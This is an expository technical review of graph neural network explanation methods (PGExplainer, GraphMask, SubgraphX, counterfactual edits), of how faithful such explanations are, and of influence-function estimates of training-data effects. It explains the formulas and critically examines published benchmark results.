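During training, PGExplainer turns the score into a random edge weight,

$$\omega_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln\epsilon-\ln(1-\epsilon)+s_{ij}}{\tau}\right),$$

with $\epsilon$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The weight exceeds 1/2 with probability $\sigma(s_{ij})$, which is 0.88 for a score of 2. A small $\tau$ pushes the weights close to 0 or 1, so the GNN mostly sees nearly whole edges instead of half edges. The loss is much like GNNExplainer's, but it adds up over many predictions. Although PGExplainer involves training, only $\psi$ changes, and the GNN's own parameters $\theta$ stay as they were.

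Yuan and colleagues timed the methods on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each. GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds per molecule. PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training, so its total time is lower for 23 or more molecules. But PGExplainer's shared network can distinguish edges only by the representations it receives. If two edges near $v$ join nodes with identical representations, they must get the same score, even where keeping just one of them would be enough.

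GraphMask, by Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, also trains a second network, but scores each edge separately in each layer of the GNN. The second network outputs a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 for the message $m_{uv}^l$ that passes from $u$ to $v$ in layer $l$, and the GNN then receives

$$\tilde m_{uv}^{l} = g_{uv}^{l}\,m_{uv}^{l} + (1-g_{uv}^{l})\,b^{l}.$$

The learned vector $b^l$ replaces messages that the gate blocks. Training minimizes the number of open gates while keeping the GNN's output within a set distance of the original. Gating each layer separately matters because the second-layer message from $q$ to $p$ also carries words from the papers around $q$. GraphMask can block that message and keep the first-layer one, whereas PGExplainer scores the link once.

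### SubgraphX and the Shapley value

Yuan and colleagues object that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score edges one by one, so the edges they select may not form a connected subgraph, and the scores ignore how parts of a graph interact. Their method, SubgraphX, searches among connected subgraphs and scores each one as a whole by its Shapley value.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a group among its players. Let the players join the group one at a time, and record how much the winnings rise when player $i$ joins. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average rise over all the orders in which the players could join. For a set $P$ of players, this is

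$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In SubgraphX, the players are parts of the input graph, and $f(S)$ is the probability of the predicted class when the trained network receives only the parts in $S$.

In the earlier example, a paper has two neighbours, $a$ and $b$, and either is enough for the network to predict "theory". Suppose the probability of "theory" is 0.2 with neither neighbour and 0.9 with either or both. Deleting one neighbour at a time gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value averages each neighbour's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. The first neighbour added raises the probability by 0.7 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.35.

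SubgraphX treats the candidate subgraph as one player and each other nearby node as a separate player. In the example, the subgraph containing only $a$ would score 0.35 and the one containing both neighbours would score 0.7. SubgraphX would therefore keep both neighbours if the size limit allowed it.

The number of possible groups doubles with every extra player, so SubgraphX makes two approximations. It limits the players to nodes that the network's $L$ layers can reach from the subgraph, and it averages over 100 random groups instead of all of them. The average approaches the Shapley value only if the groups come from random joining orders. Drawing every group with equal probability gives the Banzhaf value instead. Yuan and colleagues report that SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule and that a version without the restriction to nearby nodes took 11 times as long. But the slower version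 drew 1,000 random groups per subgraph, so most of the difference probably comes from the larger number of samples.

SubgraphX leaves a node out of a group by setting the node's features to zero. It keeps the node's edges because GNNs are very sensitive to changes in structure. In a GCN, a paper removed this way still passes on its neighbours' words in the second layer. The method therefore measures the effect of removing a node's features and captures little of the node's role in connecting other nodes.

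The search itself uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is the whole input graph, or the computation graph if the prediction concerns one node. Each branch removes a node, and if the graph falls apart, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece. At every step down the tree it picks the removal with the highest value of

$$Q+\lambda R\,\frac{\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k C_k}}{1+C}.$$

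$Q$ is the average score of the final subgraphs that this removal has led to so far, $R$ is the Shapley value of the subgraph it leaves, $C$ is the number of times the search has chosen it, and $\sum_k C_k$ is the total for all removals available at that point. The second term favours removals with a high $R$ that the search has seldom tried. A path ends when the subgraph is small enough, and after 20 paths SubgraphX returns the final subgraph with the highest score.

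Yuan and colleagues considered up to 12 removals at each step. With 100 random groups per removal and two runs of the network per group, one step can take 2,400 runs. But SubgraphX needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it also works when gradients are unavailable.

### Counterfactual input edits

A counterfactual input edit is a small change to the input graph that flips the network's prediction while the network's parameters stay fixed. Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations*, found that most of the literature agrees on the condition $\Phi(x)\neq\Phi(x')$, where $\Phi$ is the trained network, $x$ the original input and $x'$ the edited one. For numerical outputs, they require the two outputs to differ by at least a chosen threshold.

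CF-GNNExplainer, which Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, introduced for node classification, looks for such a flip using edge deletions alone. It multiplies the adjacency matrix $A_c$ of the computation graph by a matrix $B$ of zeros and ones, in which a zero deletes an edge, and minimises

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{class unchanged}]\cdot\ln P_\theta\big(\hat y \mid B\odot A_c,\,X_c\big)+\beta\cdot(\text{number of deleted edges}).$$

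The first factor is 1 while the network still predicts the original class $\hat y$, and 0 after the prediction flips. Before the flip, the loss falls as $\hat y$ becomes less probable, so the search deletes edges that support the prediction. After the flip, only the second term remains, and it pushes the search to put edges back. Zeros and ones don't give a useful gradient, so CF-GNNExplainer keeps a real number for each edge, updates that number, and deletes the edge when its sigmoid falls below 0.5. It returns the smallest set of deletions it found that flips the prediction, so the user doesn't have to choose a size in advance.

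GNNExplainer minimises $-\ln P_\theta(\hat y)$, while CF-GNNExplainer's loss uses the same quantity with the opposite sign, and the two searches can return different edges. For the paper with two neighbours that are each enough to support the prediction, GNNExplainer needs to keep only one link, but CF-GNNExplainer has to delete both.

Lucic and colleagues tested how often the difference matters by removing the edges that GNNExplainer had selected, as many as the planted motif contained. The prediction flipped for 45% of the nodes in Tree-Cycles, 65% in Tree-Grid and 18% in BA-Shapes. CF-GNNExplainer flipped 79%, 93% and 61%, and it deleted between 1.5 and 2.4 edges on average. When it deleted edges around motif nodes, at least 94% of its explanations used only motif edges. Repeated random deletions flipped the prediction for every node, but removed 503 edges on average in BA-Shapes. Some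 set of deletions would therefore have flipped the prediction for each of the 39% of nodes in BA-Shapes where CF-GNNExplainer failed, but its search didn't find one.

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations* proposes RCExplainer, which selects edges that must preserve the prediction on their own, and removing them from the graph must change it. Like PGExplainer, it trains one network to select edges for many graphs, on the grounds that a separate search for each graph can easily fit noise. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) rates RCExplainer as more robust to noisy inputs than CF-GNNExplainer.

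### Adding edges and changing features

Deleting links can't change some predictions. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an artificial loan dataset, where an applicant needs an income above 5 and more than three links to other people to be approved. Alice has an income of 6 and three links, so the network rejects her. Deleting links would move her further from approval, but adding one would get her approved.

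CF-GNNExplainer can't propose that link because it computes each entry of the edited adjacency matrix as $B_{ij}A_{ij}$. The derivative with respect to $B_{ij}$ is $A_{ij}$, which is zero for a link that doesn't exist. XPlore, from *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis et al., 2026), removes the multiplication. It gives every pair of nodes an adjustable number that starts at the pair's entry in the adjacency matrix plus a little noise, so gradient descent can add links as well as delete them. Gradient descent also adjusts a second matrix that multiplies the node features. Because multiplication leaves a zero at zero, XPlore could strengthen or weaken a word that a Cora paper contains but couldn't insert a new one.

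De Sanctis and colleagues tested XPlore on 18 datasets of graphs and measured validity, the percentage of graphs for which a method found a flip. XPlore was best or joint best on 17 of them. The comparison with deletion alone and with edge changes alone shows where the gains come from:

| Dataset | Deletions only (CF-GNNExplainer) | Deletions and additions | XPlore, with feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
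| TCR | 50.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| MUTAG | 10.1 | 45.7 | 67.6 |
| PROTEINS | 16.4 | 17.1 | 65.4 |

In TCR, the network distinguishes trees from graphs with cycles. Deleting edges can break a cycle but cannot create one, so 50% is roughly the expected result if the classes are equal in size and deletion fails for every tree. For proteins, however, adding edges hardly helps, and nearly all the gain comes from the features.

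However, De Sanctis and colleagues report that XPlore's edited graphs generally differ from the originals by many edits. The starting point may be part of the reason. According to the published procedure, a pair of nodes counts as linked if its number is zero or more, and a missing link starts with random noise around zero. About half of all missing links would then be present at the first step. For a molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds, that is more than 60 extra bonds. A network may well change its prediction for such a graph, but the change wouldn't tell a chemist much about the original molecule.

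ATEX-CF limits additions much more tightly. It borrows its candidates from research on adversarial attacks, which are changes designed to make a network err. An existing attack method proposes new links for the target node, and the links around that node are candidates for deletion. Each candidate gets a number between −1 and 1. Above 0.5 ATEX-CF adds the link, below −0.5 it deletes it, and it makes no more than a fixed number of edits, five by default. A final step undoes each edit that the flip doesn't need. The loss rewards a flip and penalises the number of edits, as in CF-GNNExplainer, and a third term penalises implausible changes. One part of this term adds up, over the nodes nearby,

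$$\frac{|\text{new degree}-\text{old degree}|}{1+\text{old degree}},$$

where a node's degree is its number of links. An extra link costs 0.2 for a paper with four links and 0.01 for one with 99. The other part penalises changes in how many of a node's neighbours are linked to each other.

Zhang, Khan and colleagues compared ten methods on six datasets by misclassification rate, drop in confidence, number of edits, plausibility and time. ATEX-CF had the best average rank, 2.4, ahead of CF-GNNExplainer at 4.7. Its plausibility rank deserves some caution, since ATEX-CF optimises for plausibility directly and most of its rivals don't. Comparing ATEX-CF with and without additions is more informative about their value. On Cora, ATEX-CF caused the network to misclassify 70% of the target papers with an average of 1.8 edits. When the experimenters made a single addition exceed the whole edit budget,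 which left only deletions, the figure dropped to 42%.

### Keeping edited graphs realistic

Zhang, Khan and colleagues point out that in a citation graph, an old paper can't cite a newer one. Their penalty depends only on degrees and neighbourhoods, so it wouldn't account for the dates. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) raise a broader problem in *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks*. A network's predictions become unreliable on graphs unlike those it was trained on. If an edited graph is that different, the prediction may have flipped because the edit removed the evidence for it or simply because the graph is unusual.

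ICExplainer generates the edited graph with a diffusion model. It first adds and removes edges at random, step by step, until little of the original structure remains. A second network then learns to reverse the process, guided by a compressed description of the original graph. This network outputs a probability for every possible edge, and ICExplainer samples the edited graph from those probabilities. It is trained to produce graphs that resemble the originals but that the GNN assigns to a different class. On MUTAG, ICExplainer flipped 84% of predictions and changed about 5% of the graph, while the next best method flipped 76% and changed 46%. These figures don't directly show whether a chemist would accept the edited molecules.

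In *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Villia, Gouidis and colleagues (2026) first use SubgraphX to find the part of the graph behind the prediction and delete a few edges there. Then a link predictor, which has learned from real graphs which edges are typical of each class, proposes new edges for the target class. If the user knows that certain bonds are impossible, training can include them as negative examples.

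### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

All these methods change the input and rerun the same network. Lucic and colleagues describe their search as the reverse of ordinary training, which adjusts the weights while the data stay constant. In research on training-data influence, "counterfactual" refers to a different training set, which gives a different network.

One of the motivating questions in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations* shows how easy it is to confuse the two meanings. Would a shop still recommend an item if the customer had not bought certain other items? A counterfactual explainer deletes those purchases from the input and runs the trained recommender again. But the recommender may have learned from the same purchases. If the customer had never made them, the shop would have trained a slightly different recommender, and editing the existing one's input cannot reveal what the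 other would have suggested.

Research on attacks distinguishes evasion, which edits the graph when the trained network makes its prediction, from poisoning, which edits the training graph and so changes the network. Zhang, Khan and colleagues draw this distinction and built ATEX-CF on evasion because it avoids retraining. In their formula for poisoning, $f(\theta^*(G'), G)$, the network is retrained on the edited graph $G'$ and makes its prediction on the original graph $G$. An edge that flips a prediction in one kind of attack may not flip it in the other.

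## How faithful are these explanations to the model?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation the network performed. Researchers can't read that computation directly from a trained GNN, so they test explanations indirectly. They check whether an explanation recovers a motif planted in the data, whether the output changes when they delete the explanation from the input or keep only the explanation, and whether repeated runs return the same explanation. An explainer can pass one test and fail another.

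### Recovering a planted motif

The 2019 experiments with houses, rings and grids used AUC, which measures how well an explainer ranks motif edges above other edges on average. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) adds a stricter score. For a motif with $k$ nodes, it compares the explainer's top $k$ nodes with the motif's nodes and divides the number in both sets by the number in either. For a five-node motif, finding four nodes gives 4/6, or 0.67, and finding three gives 3/7, or 0.43.

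The experiments used three datasets. BA-2Motif contains random graphs, each with a house-shaped group of nodes or a five-node ring. Di-Halo-Benzene contains molecules with two halogen atoms on a benzene ring, and MNIST-75sp contains images of handwritten digits cut into patches.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, overlap | Integrated Gradients, overlap | GNNExplainer, AUC | Integrated Gradients, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
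| BA-2Motif | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| MNIST-75sp | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

GNNExplainer's AUC is lower on all three than on any of the 2019 datasets. In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) found the same on eight graph-classification datasets with known motifs. GNNExplainer's AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.67, and plain saliency beat it on six.

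Groß and colleagues warn that such scores measure plausibility, meaning agreement with a known answer, and that a plausible explanation may still be unfaithful. In BA-2Motif, for example, a network can separate the two classes by detecting only rings and assigning every other graph to the house class. An explainer that returned the house would then get a perfect score for a structure the network doesn't detect.

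Di-Halo-Benzene makes this shortcut harder. There are three kinds of halogen and three ways to place the two halogen atoms on the ring, which gives nine classes. A network that classifies all nine correctly must use both the kind of halogen and the positions. But the ground-truth explanation also includes all six carbon atoms of the ring, even though a network could perhaps work out the positions from the carbons on one side.

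Groß and colleagues also built GNNs whose predictions split exactly into contributions from each node and feature, so the explanation is faithful by construction. Its overlap with the planted answer was 0.84 for the random graphs, 0.96 for the benzene molecules and 0.91 for the digits. An explanation can therefore be exactly faithful to the network and still not match the planted answer perfectly. This approach can't explain an ordinary GNN that someone already has, and the networks it uses can be less accurate. On NCI1, a set of compounds screened against lung cancer, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was 0.72, compared with 0.80 for the conventional network.

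### Fidelity by deletion and retention

Fidelity tests need no planted answer. Let $G_S$ be the explanation and $G \setminus G_S$ the input graph without it. The two usual measures are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = f(\theta, G) - f(\theta, G \setminus G_S), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = f(\theta, G) - f(\theta, G_S).$$

$\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is the drop in the network's output after deleting the explanation from the graph, and it is large if the output depends on those parts. $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ is the drop after deleting everything except the explanation, and it is near zero if the explanation alone is enough to preserve the output.

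In the earlier example, either of the paper's two neighbours is enough to raise the probability of "theory" from 0.2 to 0.9. An explanation that contains one neighbour has a $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ of 0, which is perfect, and a $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ of 0, which is the worst possible. Including both neighbours raises $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ to 0.7. The whole computation graph would score just as well, so comparing fidelity is fair only between explanations of the same size.

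Both measures run the network on graphs unlike those it trained on. *GInX-Eval* (2023) gives an example involving toxic molecules. When the network received only the explanation, a valid toxic structure, its internal representation moved closer to those of harmless molecules, and it classified the fragment as non-toxic. A retention test would count this against the explanation, although the network may have erred because it was unfamiliar with fragments. A deletion test can instead overrate an explanation, since the output may fall merely because the remaining graph is unusual.

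*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) traces the problem to a violation of machine learning's assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. It first defines fidelity using information theory. Computing this measure requires statistics of the underlying graphs that are seldom available, so the paper proposes a family of computable substitutes. It claims that these are robust to distribution shift in a wide range of scenarios, but this doesn't guarantee that they will be for any particular dataset.

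A simpler safeguard is to compare the explanation with random deletions of the same size. Random deletions also produce unusual graphs, so the comparison cancels out part of the distortion, but not all of it if the explainer's deletions produce stranger graphs than random ones do.

### Perturbing messages instead of deleting them

Luo, Yin and colleagues examine how masking affects the messages inside the network. An explainer that gives an edge the weight $\rho$ multiplies its message by $\rho$, so the message's squared length is multiplied by $\rho^2$. If all first-layer messages have equal length and a mask removes 70% of them, the average squared length falls to 30% of its original value. The next layer then starts from smaller representations, and the difference from the unmasked network tends to grow with depth. They saw the same effect when they used the known correct explanation as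 the mask, so a poor choice of edges can't be the whole cause.

Their alternative replaces the message $m$ with

$$\sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ has the same length as $m$ and a random direction. This destroys information while keeping the expected squared length of each message constant. It doesn't do the same for their sum. Ten identical messages add up to ten times the length of one, while ten in random directions add up to only about three times.

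The noise keeps predictions much closer to the original than masking does. On a task that involves counting rings in molecules, masking everything outside the correct explanation degraded the prediction by 0.57 on a normalised scale, while noise degraded it by only 0.02. But the figures for random explanations of the same size were 0.59 and 0.04, so with noise the prediction changes little almost regardless of which edges are left clean. On a second ring task, masking separated correct from random explanations somewhat (0.36 and 0.48), but noise did not (0.14 and 0.13). A perturbation that hardly disturbs the network avoids strange inputs, but it also gives little evidence about which explanation is better.

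Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, argue that perturbing edges one at a time misses their joint effect. In an NO₂ group, for example, the two bonds contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions. Their explainer divides the graph into clusters around well-connected nodes and removes each cluster as a whole. It forms the clusters without using the graph neural network, so it may split an NO₂ group across clusters. Removing whole clusters may also take the graph further from the training data.

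### A benchmark of eight explainers

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) compares eight explainers without using planted motifs. Six work backwards from the output: Saliency, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and two variants of saliency called Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution. The others are GNNExplainer and GraphMask. The comparison covers ten tasks, one about nodes and one about edges for each of five datasets: Cora, a network of GitHub developers, BA-Shapes, a graph of films and a synthetic graph. Each task uses both a two-layer GCN and a two-layer graph attention network.

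The study generated about 2 million explanations for only 100 targets per task. With ten tasks, two networks and eight explainers, that is about 125 explanations for each of the 16,000 combinations of target, network and explainer. Most of the explanations must therefore come from repeated runs on the same predictions.

Their main measure, pertinence, is a deletion test with a random baseline. For edges it works as follows:

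1. Remove edges from the computation graph one at a time, starting with the highest score, until the prediction flips, 100 edges are gone or none remain. Let $K$ be the number removed.
2. Record the network's output $C(k)$ after each removal $k$.
3. Remove edges in a random order instead, record the outputs $C_j(k)$, and repeat with up to 100 random orders.
4. Compute the share of steps at which the explainer's order gave the lower output:

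$$\text{pertinence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[C(k) < C_j(k)\big].$$

A random order should score about 0.5 if ties are rare. For features, the procedure replaces values with those of a typical example from another class. The number $K$ is a separate measure, effective compactness, for which lower is better. These are the averages for node classification:

| Explainer | Feature pertinence | Edge pertinence | Feature changes ($K$) | Edge removals ($K$) |
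|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 67.9 | 39.6 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 35.9 | 43.1 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

GNNExplainer ranked features well but ranked edges hardly better than at random. Input×Gradient did better on both and took 0.01 seconds per explanation instead of 0.87. The results for edges were similar in the other kinds of task, where GNNExplainer's pertinence was between 0.48 and 0.60 and Input×Gradient's was between 0.83 and 1.00. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as the default.

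An existing edge normally has weight 1, so its Saliency and Input×Gradient scores differ only in sign. Saliency ranks an edge that strongly opposes the prediction as high as one that strongly supports it. Deleting the opposing edge raises the output, which probably explains much of the drop from 0.86 to 0.68 between the two methods.

The high feature scores are less impressive than they look, at least on Cora. Each paper lacks most of the 1,433 words, so most steps in a random order change nothing, because neither the paper nor its replacement contains the word. An explainer can beat a random order just by ranking words that occur above words that don't. Saliency, which can rank an absent word highly, got only 0.61.

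A random order can average less than 0.5 on pertinence, because a step counts as a failure if the explainer's order and the random order it is compared with give the same output. Suppose a computation graph has five edges and the prediction doesn't flip before the last one is removed. After the fifth removal, no edges are left in either case, so at least one step in five is a tie and a random order can average at most 0.4. An explainer that scores below 0.5 therefore needn't be worse than random, and GNNExplainer's 0.54 may be further above chance than it seems.

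The differences in the number of edge removals are small compared with the variation. GNNExplainer averaged 42.8 removals and Input×Gradient 38.4, with standard deviations of about 23. When nothing flips the prediction, $K$ equals the limit or the number of edges available, which brings the averages closer together.

Nerini and colleagues also tested only explainers that handle both nodes and edges, support both classification and regression, score both edges and features, and have an explicit open-source licence. This excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, so the benchmark doesn't show that gradient methods beat graph-specific explainers in general. The team's own library is proprietary, and they offer selected snippets of code on request, which makes the results hard to check independently.

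### Stability across runs

Nerini and colleagues measure stability by explaining the same prediction twice and scaling each resulting vector of scores to length 1. Stability is 1 minus half the distance between the two vectors. The six backward methods involve no randomness, so they score 1.00. In node classification, GNNExplainer scores 0.97 for features and 0.96 for edges, and GraphMask scores 0.96 for features and 0.86 for edges.

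A stability score of 0.96 is possible even when the ranking of edges is completely unstable. Suppose every edge weight is close to 0.5 and varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. The weights from two runs are then nearly the same, and their stability is about 0.96, but the order of the edges is random. The paper's guidelines are also unclear about how good 0.96 is. They rate scores of 0.95 and above as suitable for regulatory reporting, but warn that GNNExplainer's 0.96 to 0.97 may be a problem for regulatory compliance.

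Even perfect stability says nothing about faithfulness. A rule that scored edges in alphabetical order would return the same explanation every time.

### Does GNNExplainer lack access to the network?

Nerini and colleagues attribute the success of gradient methods to their direct access to the network's weights. By their account, neither GraphMask nor GNNExplainer can see inside the network, so both have to try out random changes, and this makes their scores noisier.

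It is wrong to describe GNNExplainer as treating the network as a black box, because it needs the weights to send gradients back through the network to its masks. Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, describe it as backpropagating gradients and ran it with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser. Nerini and colleagues themselves say elsewhere that it optimises soft masks. Its randomness comes mainly from the mask's starting values. GraphMask also learns its gates by gradient descent. The black-box description is a common mistake, which also appears in Luo, Yin and colleagues and in Groß and colleagues.

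The benchmark's own numbers are also evidence against lack of access as the explanation. GNNExplainer learns its feature and edge masks with gradients from the same network, so a lack of access should have hurt both, but feature pertinence was 0.90.

Two properties of the edge mask are more likely causes, though the benchmark doesn't test either. The optimisation tends to push weights towards 0 or 1 whatever the size of an edge's effect, as He and Mishne showed, so the order of the edges it keeps may carry little information about their effects, and pertinence depends on that order. GNNExplainer also selects edges that are enough to preserve the prediction, whereas pertinence is higher for edges whose removal damages it.

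### Grading explanations by retraining

Another way to handle unfamiliar graphs is to train the network on graphs with missing edges before testing it. *GInX-Eval* removes the top-ranked edges, fine-tunes the network on the remaining graphs, and measures its accuracy again. If accuracy falls even after fine-tuning, the removed edges carried information that the rest of the graph couldn't replace. An explanation may still be right if accuracy doesn't fall, because other edges correlated with the removed ones can take their place.

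Rezaei and colleagues train new networks from scratch instead. They rank the edges in every training graph, keep only a top share such as 10% or 30%, train on the reduced graphs, and test on complete ones. They repeat this with the lowest-ranked edges. A good explainer should give high accuracy with few top edges and low accuracy with few bottom ones.

They draw a conclusion only when the new network reaches the original accuracy, which shows that the edges it saw were predictive. A failure could mean that those edges lacked information, but it could also result from difficult optimisation or the mismatch between reduced training graphs and complete test graphs.

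The comparison covered GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX, the gradient method GradCAM and random scores, on five graph-classification datasets. GNNExplainer performed about as well as random scores in most of the experiments, and none of the other methods was consistently best. On BA-2Motif with a GCN, PGExplainer found both the houses and the rings. When Rezaei and colleagues added a third class with triangles, the edges PGExplainer selected were no more useful for retraining than random ones.

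Details of the procedure, such as whether it keeps isolated nodes, can change the result considerably. Removing edges isolates some nodes, which in molecules still show which atoms are present. With few edges left, networks trained on two biochemical datasets reached 85% and 65% accuracy when these nodes were kept, but only 65% and 17% when they were removed. The paper reports the 17% for MUTAG, which has two classes, but guessing would give about 17% on the six-class ENZYME dataset, so the dataset names are probably swapped.

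Retraining also has a more basic limitation, because the new network may use edges that the original ignored. Rezaei and colleagues saw signs of this when they computed explanations for one type of GNN, then trained both that type and another on them. When trained on 30% of the edges, the second type was much more accurate than the first. Retraining can also make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. Suppose either of two motifs identifies a class and the original network uses only one of them. A faithful explanation highlights that motif, but a network trained without it can learn the other and lose no accuracy.

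Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use retraining to find out whether explanations capture the real causes of a label. They divide a dataset into quarters by a property such as molecular weight, train on one quarter and test on the others. During training, a penalty discourages the new network from responding to nodes outside the explanation. The score is the percentage by which this improves accuracy on the unfamiliar quarters:

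$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy with guidance} - \text{accuracy without}}{\text{accuracy without}} \times 100\%.$$

The study covered 11,200 trained models. In the main results, guidance from the correct explanation improved the networks by 0.01% to 10.58%. On mutagenic molecules, most explainers also helped, but less than the correct explanation did, and Input×Gradient made the network worse in two of the four settings. On artificial graphs with triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero. This was mostly an artefact of the procedure, which reduced their explanations to a path of three nodes. Such a path matches almost any part of a graph, so there was nothing to penalise.

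The reported score is also the best of the three test quarters, which biases it upward. If guidance had no effect and the three results varied independently around zero, at least one would be positive seven times out of eight.

Input×Gradient's poor result here is consistent with its success in the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues. If a network relies on a coincidence in its training data, a faithful explanation will highlight that coincidence, and guiding a new network towards it will hurt accuracy on other data. The explanation would then get a lower 2026 retraining score because it describes the original network accurately.

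These methods retrain networks to evaluate explanations, not to measure training-data influence. Rezaei and colleagues remove edges from every training graph at once and use the new network's accuracy to grade an explanation of the old one. A study of influence removes a particular element from the training data and measures how the model or its predictions change. The retraining studies also use graph classification, where each graph can have its own explanation. On Cora, a link might matter for one paper's prediction but not another's, so there would be no single reduced graph on which to retrain.

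## How is the effect of a training node or edge estimated without retraining?

Leave-one-out retraining directly measures what a training example contributed to a model by removing the example, training again and comparing the two models. Testing each of $N$ examples takes $N$ training runs, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) calls computationally prohibitive for large datasets. A graph also has more things to remove than it has training labels. Cora has 140 labelled training papers, but removing any of its 5,429 links or 2,568 other papers could also change the parameters.

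An influence function requires only the first of these training runs and uses a formula to estimate the results of the others. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) date the method to the early 1970s. It was designed for independent examples, so applying it to a graph takes extra steps.

### The formula for independent examples

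Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$. Training looks for the parameters that minimise

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

The last term, called regularisation, penalises large parameters, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Write $\hat\theta$ for the minimum.

The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ has one number for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on example $i$ rises as that parameter increases. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole objective is zero:

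$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta) + \lambda\hat\theta = 0.$$

The gradients of individual examples sum to zero at $\hat\theta$, but each is usually nonzero, so removing one example makes the sum nonzero and moves the minimum.

To find out how far, give example $i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $J + \epsilon\,\ell_i$. The new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$ satisfies

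$$\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of $J$ at $\hat\theta$, a square table with a row and a column for every parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the gradient changes as one parameter increases, so the table describes how sharply the objective curves in each direction. A small move is enough to bring the gradient back to zero in a direction where the objective curves sharply, but the minimum has to move much further where it is nearly flat. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ accounts for this difference.

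In $J$, each example has weight $1/N$. Removing example $i$ therefore means setting $\epsilon = -1/N$, and the estimated change in the parameters is

$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

This is a linear extrapolation. The derivative is exact for a tiny change in the example's weight, and the formula assumes the minimum keeps moving at the same rate until the example is fully removed.

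### Checking the sign

The preprint by Chen and colleagues gives the removal formula with a minus sign and without the factor $1/N$. With a minus sign, the formula would describe adding an example. Removing example $i$ from training can't lower the loss on that example, and the formula above estimates the change in that loss as $\frac{1}{N}\nabla\ell_i^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$, which is never negative when $H$ is positive definite. Zhu and Cangelosi, Rubinstein and Hopkins, and Heo and colleagues also have the positive sign, as does a proof in the appendix of Chen and colleagues' preprint.

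The estimate can be checked on a model with one parameter, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with loss $\frac12(\theta - x_i)^2$ and no regularisation. The best parameter is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the number 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, so removing it should change the parameter by about $-6/4 = -1.5$, to 2.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the estimated change has the right sign but is too small. With a minus sign in the formula, the estimated parameter would have been 5.5.

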